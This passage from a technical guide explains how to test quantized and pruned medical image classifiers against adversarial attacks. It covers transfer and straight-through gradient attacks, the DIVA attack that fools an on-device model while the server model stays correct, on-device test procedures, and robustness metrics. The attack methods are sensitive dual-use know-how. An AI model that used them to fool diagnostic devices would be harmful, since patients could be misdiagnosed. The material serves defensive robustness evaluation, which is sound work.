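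Post-training quantization (PTQ) converts a trained network. Static PTQ uses fixed scales measured on sample images, while dynamic PTQ computes activation scales for each input. Quantization-aware training (QAT) simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it.

### Why the gradient disappears

A plot of the rounded value against the original value looks like a staircase. Huckelberry and colleagues explain that its slope is zero on each step and undefined at each jump. A network's gradient is the product of the slopes of its successive layers, so rounding every value in one layer makes the gradient zero. FGSM then adds ε times the sign of zero, which is zero, and returns the original image. A tester who doesn't check for a zero gradient would record the model as perfectly robust.

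Estimating the gradient from queries only partly avoids the problem, because a small change to one colour value may not change any output. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, estimated gradients this way for three versions of a CIFAR-10 network. On average, 70.2% of the gradient entries were zero for the 32-bit version, 72.7% for the 16-bit version and 88.2% for the 8-bit version.

The final scores are also coarse. In Google's specification, an INT8 softmax layer, which turns raw scores into probabilities, outputs multiples of 1/256 up to a maximum of 255/256, or 99.6%. While a confident diagnosis stays at that maximum, an attacker who uses its probability to guide a query attack can't tell whether the attack is making progress.

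### Four ways to attack an INT8 network

The easiest method is to compute perturbations on the FP32 parent and run the altered images through the INT8 network. A developer always has the parent, and the two networks are usually very similar. *Lightweight Security-by-Design for TinyML Models in Constrained Embedded Environments* cites an experiment in which perturbations computed on a powerful computer fooled models on two small devices, an ESP32 and a Raspberry Pi. The attack should use the whole perturbation budget, because an image that barely fools the parent may not fool the INT8 network.

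A straight-through gradient lets the tester attack the rounded network directly. The forward pass rounds as usual, but the backward pass treats rounding as having a slope of 1 inside the integer range and 0 outside it. In the example above, the next layer receives 1.294, and the gradient passes back to 1.3 unchanged. This gradient is strictly incorrect, but it points the attack in roughly the right direction.

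To use it, the tester needs a simulated copy, a floating-point network that rounds wherever the shipped model does. Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Models*, note that an attacker can build one from the weights, scales and zero points in the phone's own file. *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024) describes a tool that translates a TensorFlow Lite file into ONNX, an exchange format, adjusts the parts that PyTorch can't handle, and produces a PyTorch model that can compute gradients.

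Costa and Pinto left straight-through gradients out of their tests because, they argue, the format used on microcontrollers doesn't support them. They add that converting the network back to 32-bit numbers and attacking the result is a transfer attack. That is true if the conversion drops the rounding, but a simulated copy keeps the rounding, and an attack can succeed without an exact gradient.

Query attacks run on the device and need no copy of the model, but they are slow, and the flat steps in a quantized model's output can stall them. They can also fail for reasons unrelated to quantization. In Costa and Pinto's person-detection task, two label-only attacks, Boundary and GeoDA, fooled none of the three versions of the network, not even the undefended 32-bit one. White-box attacks had cut the 32-bit version's accuracy to nearly 0%, so it was not robust even though the label-only attacks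 failed.

An outsider without the model file can train a surrogate model on the device's outputs. A developer has little reason to do this except to measure what such an outsider could achieve. Developers should be able to do most of their testing with the parent model and the simulated copy, using a short query attack on the device as a check.

### Auditing the malaria study

Hasan and colleagues tested whether quantization protects a malaria classifier. They fine-tuned Swin-Tiny, a vision transformer with 29 million parameters, on images of single blood cells and converted it to INT8. Under FGSM, the INT8 version kept 68% accuracy while the FP32 version fell to 15%. However, 20-step PGD at ε = 0.03 reduced the INT8 version's accuracy to 0%. The INT8 version kept 81% accuracy on adversarial images generated using MobileNetV3, even at ε = 0.1.

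The 0% result is enough to support their main conclusion, that INT8 gives no protection against a determined white-box attacker. Their explanation of the 68% is much weaker. They attribute it to gradient masking, arguing that rounding flattened the INT8 network's gradient and made it unreliable for FGSM, while PGD overcame this by taking repeated steps.

But the paper's pseudocode (Algorithm 3) computes the FGSM and PGD gradients on the FP32 Swin-Tiny, which has no rounding to flatten them, and then tests both versions on the same altered images. PyTorch's INT8 layers can't compute gradients anyway. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, both INT8 results come from attacks transferred from the FP32 model, and gradient masking in the INT8 model can't explain the gap between 15% and 68%.

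No other explanation fits well either. The two versions behave almost identically in other tests. Their internal features have a cosine similarity of 0.987 (1 would mean the same direction), and they scored 82% and 81% on the MobileNetV3 images. ViT-Tiny, another transformer in the study, showed no gap between its FP32 and INT8 versions under FGSM.

The pseudocode may also differ from the code that produced the results. It starts the MobileNetV3 transfer attack from the finished white-box PGD images, although Hasan and colleagues write that they used only MobileNetV3's gradients. If those images had already brought accuracy to 0%, one more step would be unlikely to raise it to 81%. The replication code is public, so someone could settle the question by saving the FGSM images and running them through both versions. Until then, the 68% is not good evidence of either masking or protection.

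The study also provides almost no evidence about quantized MobileNets. Hasan and colleagues applied dynamic quantization only to linear layers, and PyTorch's table of supported layers confirms that this method doesn't cover convolutions. Most of Swin-Tiny's weights are in linear layers, so its file shrank from 110.14 to 27.89 megabytes. MobileNetV3 consists mainly of convolutions, and its file stayed at 6.21 megabytes and its accuracy at 96.26%, with an identical confidence interval. The "INT8" MobileNetV3 was therefore practically the FP32 network, so its collapse under PGD is evidence about the FP32 model.

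Some of the hardware figures also need caution. Hasan and colleagues report peak memory of 0.01 megabytes for Swin-Tiny, but a single 224×224 colour image takes 0.15 megabytes at one byte per value. They give the INT8 accuracy as 97.90% in the text and 98.04% in the results table. They took every measurement on a general-purpose processor and acknowledge that phone and microcontroller chips may round differently.

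### Why studies disagree about protection

Costa and Pinto tested three small image classifiers on a microcontroller, in 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit versions. One sorted everyday objects (CIFAR-10), one detected people, and one identified coffee plant diseases. They ran query attacks on each version directly, and also made altered images on the 32-bit version and showed them to the others. The results for the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network, which had 87.5% clean accuracy, depend heavily on the method:

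| Attack | 32-bit accuracy | 8-bit accuracy, attacked directly | 8-bit accuracy, images made on the 32-bit parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO (estimates gradients from scores) | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square, ℓ∞ | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary (label only) | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| DeepFool (smallest change) | 6.6% | Not run | 78.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | 0.0% | Not run | 75.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ∞ | 0.0% | Not run | 5.6% |
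| AutoAttack | 7.1% | Not run | 9.8% |

The 8-bit network kept most of its accuracy under the direct Square attack but almost none on the AutoAttack images. Running only the direct Square attack would therefore give the false impression that 8-bit arithmetic protected the network. ZOO failed completely when run directly on the 8-bit network because it never found a useful change, but the images it made by attacking the 32-bit parent cut the 8-bit network's accuracy by more than half.

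The attacks that transferred worst, such as DeepFool, search for the smallest change that fools the parent, and rounding inside the 8-bit network can undo the effect of such a small change. Costa and Pinto read the poor transfer as evidence that 8-bit networks keep images further from the boundary. They also cite the Boundary attack, which needed an average ℓ2 change of 1.38 to fool the 8-bit network and 0.19 to fool the 32-bit one. But these distances are only upper limits on the smallest change that would work, because an attack that performs poorly on the flat steps created by rounding will also find larger changes than necessary.

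Another of their explanations is harder to accept. They report a cosine similarity of 0 between the gradients of the 32-bit and 8-bit CIFAR-10 networks, meaning that the gradients point in unrelated directions. But AutoAttack images made on one network work almost as well on the other, which would be surprising if the gradients were unrelated. The 0 seems at least as likely to come from an error in converting the 8-bit network back to 32-bit numbers, which they did before measuring the gradients.

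Huckelberry and colleagues attacked the same kinds of network without using the model file. They sent 50,000 images to an 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifier, recorded its labels and used them to fine-tune a surrogate model pretrained on ImageNet. The surrogate agreed with the target on about 83% of images. Adversarial images generated on the surrogate with PGD cut the target's accuracy from 85.3% to 38.0%. Collecting the labels would take 3.4 hours on the slowest of the three microcontrollers they timed.

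Costa and Pinto conclude that standard attacks make quantized networks look safer than they are, which fits their table. They also claim that their attack exploits a weakness specific to quantized hardware, but their control experiment contradicts this. The same attack cut the 32-bit version's accuracy from 84.8% to 40.2%, a loss of 44.6 points, compared with 47.3 points for the 8-bit version.

The comparison with earlier attacks is also uneven. Huckelberry and colleagues took the earlier attacks' results from Costa and Pinto, who set different limits on how much an attack could change an image. For example, the ℓ∞ Square attack changed colour values by at most about 0.01, compared with 0.03 for the surrogate attack. Huckelberry and colleagues also list only direct attacks, and the strongest of these that uses scores lowered the 8-bit network's accuracy by 19.7 points. Images made by running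 AutoAttack on the parent lowered it by 77.7 points, although an outsider would first have to obtain the parent.

Huckelberry and colleagues' two-class task, person detection, is closer to medical screening. Their surrogate attack lowered accuracy by only 10.4 points with PGD and 12.7 with FGSM. They suggest that a single boundary between two classes is harder to cross, but a poor surrogate is probably the main reason. The surrogate's accuracy was at most 72%, compared with about 86% for the target. AutoAttack images generated from the true parent model reduced the accuracy of Costa and Pinto's 8-bit person detector to 2.2%.

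The two groups' measurements are compatible because quantization hinders an attacker who relies on the INT8 network's coarse outputs but hardly hinders one who can compute perturbations on a good 32-bit copy. Since attackers can choose their method, the lower accuracy is the one to report.

### A comparison carried through to the chip

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, ran the most complete version of this test, although on brain signals instead of images. Their compact convolutional networks read electrical recordings from the scalp and identify which of four movements a person is imagining. They trained each network with three random seeds for each of nine people, kept the attack fixed and changed only the compression. These are the results for one of the networks, EEGNet, under 20-step PGD with five random starts:

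| Version | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 57.4% | 22.8% |
| INT8, post-training | 57.4% | 22.6% |
| INT8, quantization-aware | 57.5% | 22.5% |
| Half the weights removed | 58.4% | 23.6% |
| 70% of the weights removed | 26.0% | 24.0% |

They attacked a simulated INT8 network with usable gradients, then checked transfer in both directions using a measure called transfer efficiency:

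transfer efficiency = (clean accuracy − accuracy under transferred images) ÷ (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack)

A value of 1 means that transferred images do as much damage as a direct attack. For post-training INT8, images made on the FP32 network reduced accuracy to 22.78% and the direct attack reduced it to 22.57%, which gives a value of 0.994. Images made on the INT8 network worked just as well on the FP32 network (0.997). If the INT8 gradients had been masked, the FP32 images should have done clearly more damage than the direct attack.

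Rehman and Shafique then ran the post-training INT8 networks on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for edge devices. The predictions on the device matched the simulation's for about 97–98% of EEGNet inputs and 95% of inputs to the other network, with and without an attack. EEGNet took more than twice as long to run in INT8, because the chip's software ran one layer in FP32 and kept converting between formats. A tester therefore can't assume that a file labelled INT8 runs entirely in 8-bit arithmetic.

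Quantization-aware training had no effect here, but *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2025) reports a large one. Under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.03, the full-precision image classifier had 3.2% accuracy, the post-training quantized version 8.3% and the quantization-aware version 52.6%. The quantization-aware version's gradients may be misleading, so testers should also try adversarial images made on the other two versions against it before crediting the training method.

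Guesmi and colleagues also tested visible patches, which someone could fix to a lens. Dynamic quantization to 8 bits weakened some patches considerably but didn't stop any of them. Patches that fooled 32-bit networks 84–96% of the time fooled the quantized versions 42–84% of the time.

### Pruned networks

Pruning sets a network's least important weights to zero, and developers usually then train the network further to recover accuracy. The tester can run the usual white-box attacks directly on the pruned network because pruning, unlike quantization, doesn't make the outputs change in steps. If the developer also quantizes the network, the tester needs a copy that simulates quantization and keeps the pruned weights at zero.

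Attacking only the parent model is a riskier way to test a pruned model than an INT8 one. After Rehman and Shafique removed half the weights, transfer efficiency between the pruned and unpruned models fell to 0.90–0.96, depending on the network and the direction of transfer, although direct attacks worked as well as before pruning. The pruned network's gradients pointed in a slightly different direction from the parent's, with a cosine similarity of 0.90–0.92, compared with over 0.99 for post-training INT8.

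An over-pruned model can appear robust because its accuracy has little room to fall. The version with 70% of its weights removed lost only two percentage points of accuracy under attack, but its accuracy before the attack was already about what random guessing among four classes would give.

### When the server gives the right answer

A standard attack on the INT8 network usually fools the FP32 parent as well, so someone who checks the image on the server may notice. Hao and colleagues designed an attack, DIVA, that avoids this. It runs PGD with a loss that compares the two networks' probabilities for the correct class:

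DIVA loss = server model's probability − c × edge model's probability

Raising this loss keeps the server model correct while pushing the edge model towards a mistake. The constant c, normally 1, sets how much the attack favours fooling the edge model over keeping the server model correct. In one example, the server model classified an image as a pineapple with 100.0% confidence and the edge model did so with 98.5%, so the loss started at 0.015. The attack raised it to at least 0.55. The server model still classified the image as a pineapple, with 76.1% confidence, but the edge model classified it as a pile of stones with 79.2% confidence.

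Hao and colleagues tested ResNet50, MobileNet and DenseNet121 on 3,000 ImageNet pictures that both versions of each network classified correctly. The DIVA attack, limited to 8 grey levels and 20 steps, fooled the quantized model but not the server model on 92.3–97% of the pictures, compared with 30.2–50.9% for ordinary PGD. Against pruned models, DIVA succeeded on 98–100%.

Without an attack, exactly one of the two versions, original or quantized, was correct on 6.3% of images for MobileNet and 8.1% for ResNet50. Most of this disagreement doesn't show up in average accuracy because gains and losses partly cancel out. Quantizing MobileNet lowered its accuracy by only 1.7 points, but 1,199 images became wrong and 677 became right. DIVA searches for inputs on which the two versions differ, and it can produce one from almost any image.

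The attacker doesn't need the server model. When Hao and colleagues had only the quantized model and trained a stand-in for the server model, their attack succeeded on 71.1–96.2% of images. With stand-ins for both models, the success rate fell to 30.3–77.2%. They ran all their tests on a server, using networks with 1,000 classes and a face recognition model, so the rates for a compact network with two or three diagnoses could be quite different.

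Measuring a medical app's robust accuracy only on the server model before release misses images that fool the phone's model but not the server's. After a complaint, an investigator who reruns the patient's photograph on the server may get the correct diagnosis and blame the camera or the user. The manufacturer should therefore archive every released model file with the software needed to run it.

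A service could detect DIVA by recording the phone's diagnosis and comparing it with the server's. This check would flag every successful DIVA image, but it would also flag ordinary disagreements, about 63 in every 1,000 images at MobileNet's ImageNet rate, so somebody would have to review the flagged images.

### Testing the shipped file on the shipped hardware

Google warns that hardware makers may depart slightly from its specification, so two devices can give different outputs for the same file. A simulation is therefore a good place to compute attacks, but the final count should come from the device. The following procedure assumes that the tester has the FP32 parent:

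1. Take the model file from the released app, not from the training folder. Record its hash, the software version, the phone model and the processor that runs the network (main processor, graphics chip or AI accelerator).
2. List the number format of every layer. A fully quantized file should be about a quarter of the parent's size, so a 13.6-megabyte MobileNetV2 should shrink to roughly 3.4 megabytes.
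3. Build a simulated copy using the file's own weights, scales and zero points. Run the unaltered test images through the parent, the copy and the device, and compare the predictions image by image. If the copy and the device agree on much less than 95%, check the cropping, resizing and input scaling first.
4. Run the chosen white-box attacks on both the parent and the copy at the same ε. Save the final image from every run, including the runs that failed, because some of those images may still fool the device.
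5. Add a DIVA run if anyone uses the server model to approve releases or investigate errors.
6. Round the altered images to whole grey levels, save them without compression loss and feed them through the app's own preprocessing on the device. If the threat model includes JPEG compression, apply it at this point.
7. Run a query attack on the device for a small sample, such as 50 images, because these attacks are slow on a phone.
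8. Repeat step 6 on each type of processor that the app may use.

As in AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. If the model on the device is 12% accurate on adversarial images made with the parent and 9% accurate on those made with the simulated copy, but classifies only 7% of the test images correctly in both sets, the robust accuracy to report is 7%.

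Replaying the saved images takes little time. Ten altered versions of each of 500 images need 5,000 predictions, as many as one run of the Square attack can use on a single image. If the query attack often succeeds on images on which every other attack failed, the simulated copy or the white-box attack probably has a fault, and the tester should fix it before reporting any results.

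## Measuring the damage

After the attacks, the tester has the true diagnosis for each image and the model's predictions before and after the attack. The same attack can look mild or severe depending on how the tester summarises these results.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. An image that the model misclassifies without an attack counts as a failure, because an attacker is free to change nothing. Attack success rate usually excludes such images and is the share of the rest that the model misclassifies under attack.

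An attack's success rate depends on which images are in the denominator. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, the model correctly classified 44 of 74 mammograms with cancer and 319 of 364 without, then misclassified redrawn versions of 42 and 209 of those. The attack therefore succeeded on 95% and 66% of the correctly classified images, but on 57% of all images in each group. The redrawing had no limit ε on the size of the change, but the rates are calculated the same way for small perturbations.

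| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 363 / 438 | 82.9% |
| Success rate, initially correct images | 251 / 363 | 69.1% |
| Success rate, all images | 251 / 438 | 57.3% |
| Success rate, mean of the two classes | (95.5% + 65.5%) / 2 | 80.5% |
| Robust accuracy | 112 / 438 | 25.6% |

Three of these rows could appear in an abstract as "the attack success rate". With the usual denominator, a reader can convert one measure into the other:

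robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Some papers define a successful attack more loosely. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) count an attack as successful if it changes the model's prediction, so an attack that corrects a wrong diagnosis also counts.

A low success rate can also make a poor model look better than it is. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero report retention, which is performance under attack divided by the same model's clean performance. Under PGD, the attention-based network ABMIL retained 0.30 and their compact transformer ZACH-ViT retained 0.18, but ABMIL had lower clean performance on most datasets. A model with 60% clean accuracy that retains 0.30 ends at 18%, the same as a model with 90% clean accuracy that retains 0.20.

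### Accuracy at several values of ε

Robust accuracy at one ε is a single point on a curve, and two models' curves can cross. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, ran AutoAttack on DenseNet121 networks that identify bird species. They trained some on ordinary adversarial images and others on adversarial images that left the most informative regions untouched. These are average accuracies over five training runs:

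| Training | Clean | 1 grey level | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 37.4% | 30.8% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Informative regions untouched | 63.3% | 50.1% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 1.7% |

A test at 2 grey levels favours the second method, and a test at 8 favours the first.

The median minimum perturbation summarizes the curve in one number. The tester finds the smallest ε that makes the model misclassify each image, then takes the median of these values. The median works better than the mean because the attack may fail on some images at every ε tried, leaving them without an exact value. Like the Carlini-Wagner distances, the result is an upper limit on the true value.

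The median also depends on which images are counted. Over all images, it is about 1 grey level for the second method, the point at which accuracy falls below 50%. It is 0 for the first method, because those networks misclassify more than half of the images without an attack. Over only the images that were initially classified correctly, linear interpolation between the points in the table gives a median of about 2.5 grey levels for the second method and 3.4 for the first, which reverses the order.

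A curve of accuracy against attack strength is only useful if it covers the range where accuracy falls. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, attacked a chest X-ray classifier at 14 strengths up to ε = 0.3. Accuracy fell from 89.3% to 34.7%, but half of that fall occurred by the smallest strength, 0.021. Accuracy then rose from 62% to 64% at the next strength, although they describe the decline as monotonic. Their one-step attack probably overshot, and the rise would have disappeared if they had counted each image misclassified at one strength as misclassified at all larger strengths.

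### Why accuracy misleads in screening

Suppose a screening app classifies 1,000 images, 50 of which show disease. Its sensitivity (the share of diseased images it flags) and specificity (the share of healthy images it clears) are both 90%. An attacker makes the app miss 40 of the 45 diseased images it would have flagged and leaves the healthy images unchanged.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
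| Diseased images flagged | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Healthy images cleared | 855 of 950 | 855 of 950 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 10% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Flagged images that show disease | 45 of 140 (32%) | 5 of 100 (5%) |

Accuracy drops by only four points because 95% of the images are healthy. Calling every image healthy would give 95% accuracy. But the app is now useless for telling diseased images from healthy ones, because it flags 10% of each.

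The overall attack success rate also obscures how many detected cases the attack causes the classifier to miss. The attack changed 40 of 900 initially correct answers (4.4%), but all 40 were among the 45 cases the classifier had detected, so the success rate on those cases was 89%. Evaluations of screening classifiers should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately, before and under attack.

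With more than two diagnoses, the result also depends on which wrong answers count as a success under the threat model. In Gabriel and Yusuf's test at ε = 0.021, accuracy on images from 50 COVID-19 patients fell from 100% to 72%. But 13 of the 14 errors were diagnoses of another pneumonia and only one was a diagnosis of normal, so an app that refers anyone with an abnormal chest would still have referred 49 of the 50 patients.

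Some errors also do more harm than others. If clinicians judge a missed case to be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm from the screening app's errors is 5 × 20 + 95 = 195 units before the attack and 45 × 20 + 95 = 995 after it. An attack that instead added 40 false alarms would also lower accuracy to 86%, but would raise the harm only to 235 units. The ratio of 20 is invented for this example, and a tester should agree on the real one with clinicians before seeing any results.

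*AI in Dermato-Oncology* (2026) shows that errors can be concentrated in one class even without an attack. One general-purpose vision-language model correctly classified all 26 benign skin lesions but missed 22 of 26 melanomas, and still had an overall accuracy of 58%.

### AUC and the decision threshold

AUC depends only on how a model ranks the images, not on the device's threshold. An attack can push AUC well below 0.5, as in the transfer tests on retinal photographs. Ghaffari Laleh's group reduced the AUC of a network that distinguishes two types of stomach cancer from 0.782 to 0.000. Reversing the network's answers would not make it perfect, as it normally would at an AUC of 0, because the attack used each patient's true diagnosis to push the score the wrong way.

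An attack can also make a device miss diseased images without changing its AUC. Suppose three diseased images have raw scores of 3, 2 and 1, three healthy images have −1, −2 and −3, and the device flags anything above 0. A universal pattern that lowers every score by 4 preserves the ranking, so AUC stays at 1, but the device no longer flags any of the diseased images.

The tester should set the threshold before the attack and keep it, because a device in a clinic will not adjust its threshold in response to an attack. Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* with a model for detecting 15 diseases, choosing each disease's threshold on separate validation images and reusing it for the attacked ones.

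The meaning of a published AUC can depend on which images the attacker altered and which labels the calculation uses. If the threat is hidden disease, the calculation should combine attacked diseased images with unaltered healthy ones. The mammogram study reports an AUC of 0.82 on real images and 0.94 on altered ones. It swapped the labels of the altered images, so the higher figure means that the attack worked. Against the original diagnoses, that figure would be 0.06.

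### Confidence and referral

Many devices refer uncertain images to a clinician. Whether this helps depends on the model's confidence in its wrong answers, which varies with the attack. In *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, a single misleading word placed on the image or in its file data cut accuracy to near zero, while the models' stated confidence stayed at least as high as before. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a universal pattern added to tissue images tended instead to spread the probability over several wrong classes.

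Images from a Carlini-Wagner attack on a two-class model end up with confidence close to 50%, so a rule that refers any image with confidence below 80% would catch nearly all of them. PGD keeps raising the loss after the diagnosis has changed and can raise confidence in the wrong answer to 99%. To test the rule fairly, the attack must therefore produce a wrong answer with confidence above 80%.

The tester can then sort the results into correct, wrong and referred. After the screening attack, the app misses 45 diseased images. If the rule refers 30 of them, 15 patients are still falsely reassured. The report should also give the share of unaltered images that the rule refers, because an app could avoid every miss by referring every image, which would make it useless. An attacker might also try to trigger referrals to overload a clinic.

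Some systems add a separate detector for altered images. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* found that detectors caught large perturbations more reliably than small ones, although large ones damaged the classifier more. The greatest risk may therefore lie at an intermediate ε, so the curve should show the share of images that are both misclassified and not referred at every ε.

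### PSNR and SSIM

PSNR, the closeness measure mentioned earlier, converts the average squared change in an image into decibels. For 8-bit images,

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / RMS change)

where the RMS change is the square root of the average squared change, in grey levels. FGSM moves almost every value by exactly ε, so its PSNR follows directly from ε and adds no information.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images, often 11×11 pixels, and averages the results. A value of 1 means identical. For each window,

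SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + 6.5)(2σₓᵧ + 58.5)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + 6.5)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + 58.5)]

Here μ is a window's mean brightness, σ² is its variance and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two versions. The constants are the usual ones for 8-bit images. The table shows the approximate effect of randomly raising or lowering each pixel value by the same amount. The textured area has a standard deviation of 20 grey levels.

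| Change at every value | PSNR | SSIM, flat area | SSIM, textured area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 grey level | 48.1 dB | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 42.1 dB | 0.94 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 36.1 dB | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 30.1 dB | 0.48 | 0.93 |

Unlike PSNR, SSIM accounts for the way texture hides noise. Bortsova and colleagues saw a similar effect by eye. Perturbations limited to about 2.6 grey levels left a subtle but visible pattern on chest X-rays and were almost imperceptible on retinal photographs and tissue images. Wang's group calls its pattern visually imperceptible, but reports clear visual perturbations after adding the same pattern to a different tissue dataset.

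Fixed PSNR and SSIM cut-offs are a poor substitute for looking at the images. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* treats images as indistinguishable above a PSNR of 40 dB and an SSIM of 0.985. But brightening one 22×22 square of a plain mid-grey 224×224 image by 20 grey levels makes a change that anyone would see, and the image still passes both cut-offs. The square covers only about 1% of the image, so PSNR is still about 42 dB, and average SSIM stays above 0.985 because few of the windows it is averaged over touch the square.

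Neither measure indicates how much harm an attack does. Pal and colleagues' most damaging attack, which rebuilds the X-ray with an image generator, had the highest SSIM (0.91), while FGSM had the lowest (0.52). In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between success rate and either measure. A similarity score also doesn't show whether the attack changed the one spot that mattered for the diagnosis.

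### What clinicians see

In a reader study, researchers can ask clinicians to diagnose an image or to judge whether someone has altered it. The diagnoses test whether the correct answer has stayed the same, which is the assumption behind every adversarial example. The judgments about alteration measure how likely clinicians are to notice an attack.

Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021), in *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, asked the diagnosis question about small perturbations. They took 20 patches of breast tissue containing tumour that a ResNet-18 had classified correctly, and perturbed them until it missed all 20. A pathologist, unaware of the correct labels, then read two copies of every original and every perturbed patch:

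| | Originals | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour patches found, first set | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Tumour patches found, second set | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Found by the network | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

This small study is unusually informative because the pathologist repeated the readings. The two readings of the original patches differed from each other as much as any reading of the originals differed from any reading of the perturbed patches. But a study with one reader and 20 patches can't rule out a moderate effect, and every patch contained tumour, so the result doesn't cover false alarms.

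Pal's team reports larger changes. The clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of altered X-rays in a test for atelectasis (partial lung collapse), but for only 73.8% when there were many possible diseases. Apparently only one clinician took part. Some readings may have changed because the clinician was inconsistent, which repeated readings of the originals would have measured. Others may have changed because the generator altered the visible disease, in which case the model's answer should have changed too. A tester should count such images separately from successful attacks.

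In the mammogram study, five radiologists judged whether 436 images, half of them altered, were real. The reader who caught the most fakes (71%) also recognised 94% of the real images. Another caught 51% of the fakes and recognised only 65% of the real images. The radiologists then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images and tried again on a new set. The reader who had caught 51% of the fakes now caught 65%, but recognised only 49% of the real images, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. The least experienced reader's detection rate fell from 44% to 27%.

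In the largest of these viewing studies to test small perturbations, Redgrave and Czajka showed bird photographs to 330 lay people after giving them examples of altered images. Participants nearly always missed changes of 1 grey level, but most noticed changes of 4, and over 80% noticed changes of 8. Perturbations of the size usually allowed in tests on small hardware can therefore be visible in photographs.

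Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues got a very different result when they showed one doctor three tissue images at 50 attack strengths. They estimated a detection threshold of ε = 0.19 for attacks on a ResNet, which would be 48 grey levels if ε is on a scale from 0 to 1. Texture may explain part of the difference, but three images are too few to set an attack budget for a device.

A better study would use several clinicians, include healthy images and repeat some originals. It should also avoid showing a reader two versions of a case close together. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* describes a study of blur that solved this problem. Ten radiologists read the same 720 mammography exams, but each saw a given exam at a different level of blur. The same design would work for different values of ε.

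### Uncertainty and comparisons

If a model misclassifies all 660 test images under attack, its measured robust accuracy is 0%, but the true rate could be higher. A model with a true rate of p would misclassify all 660 with probability (1 − p)⁶⁶⁰. Setting this probability to 5% gives p = 0.45%, the upper 95% bound. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of images. If the model misclassifies all 50 diseased images under attack, the upper bound on its sensitivity is 5.8%.

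This bound accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of images. If an attack fails on all 660, its success rate is probably below 0.45%, but that isn't evidence that the classifier is safe, because a better attack might succeed on every image.

Simple confidence intervals, which add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, have zero width at 0% and 100%, a problem the Wilson interval avoids. Gabriel and Yusuf state that they used the Wilson interval, but their published limits match the simple formula, and they report an interval of 89.3–89.3% for a clean accuracy of 89.3% on 150 images, where the Wilson interval would be 83.4–93.3%. When patients contribute several images each, the tester should bootstrap by resampling whole patients, because images of the same patient tend to fail together.

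Comparing two models on the same images calls for a paired test. Suppose 60 of 500 images survive on model A and 40 on model B, with 30 surviving on both. Then 30 survive only on A and 10 only on B. McNemar's test uses just those 40 images and computes the probability that a fair coin would split them at least as unevenly as 30 to 10, which gives p = 0.002. Treating the results as if they came from different images gives p = 0.035.

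Neither test covers variation between training runs, so showing that one architecture is more robust than another also requires training several copies of each and attacking them all. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained five copies and compared the AUCs with unpaired t-tests. They describe their transformer as significantly more robust at three attack strengths, but the p-values were 0.06, 0.04 and 0.01, without correction for multiple tests. The first is above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the second would not be significant after correction.

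### Blur, noise and compression

The MedMNIST-C benchmark applies realistic faults, such as noise, blur, contrast changes and compression, to small medical images. Tests like this measure how well a model classifies images from a poor camera or a badly saved file. An adversarial test checks whether any change within the perturbation budget is harmful, however unlikely that change is to occur by chance.

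A model's robustness to ordinary image faults can differ widely from its robustness to adversarial attacks, and averaging the two into one score would hide the difference. Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero tested noise, blur, brightness and contrast changes, JPEG compression and masked-out patches, each at three severities. ZACH-ViT retained 92% of its clean performance under these faults, but only 23% under the FGSM attack and 18% under PGD. Of the four networks tested, ZACH-ViT had the best average rank under ordinary faults and ABMIL the third best, but ABMIL ranked first under PGD.

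The random noise control shows that size alone doesn't make a change harmful. Gabriel and Yusuf don't clearly separate size from harm when they suggest that classifiers may already be in an adversarial "danger zone" because scanner differences and compression cause changes similar in size to adversarial ones.

The report should also include ordinary image faults, such as blur and JPEG compression, in separate rows from the attacks but with the same images, threshold and measures. These faults may matter more than attacks in a village clinic with an old phone. Their severity should match how the device is used, for example its actual JPEG setting and the blur from a typical unsteady hand. Heavy blur can also remove the signs of disease, so a clinician's performance on the same blurred images is a fairer standard than the model's accuracy on clean images.

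### A reporting table

The figures below come from the screening example, with 95% Wilson intervals that assume one image per patient.

| Report | Example or required detail |
|---|---|
| Test set | 1,000 images, 50 with disease, and the number of patients |
| Attack | Goal, access, ε in grey levels and methods |
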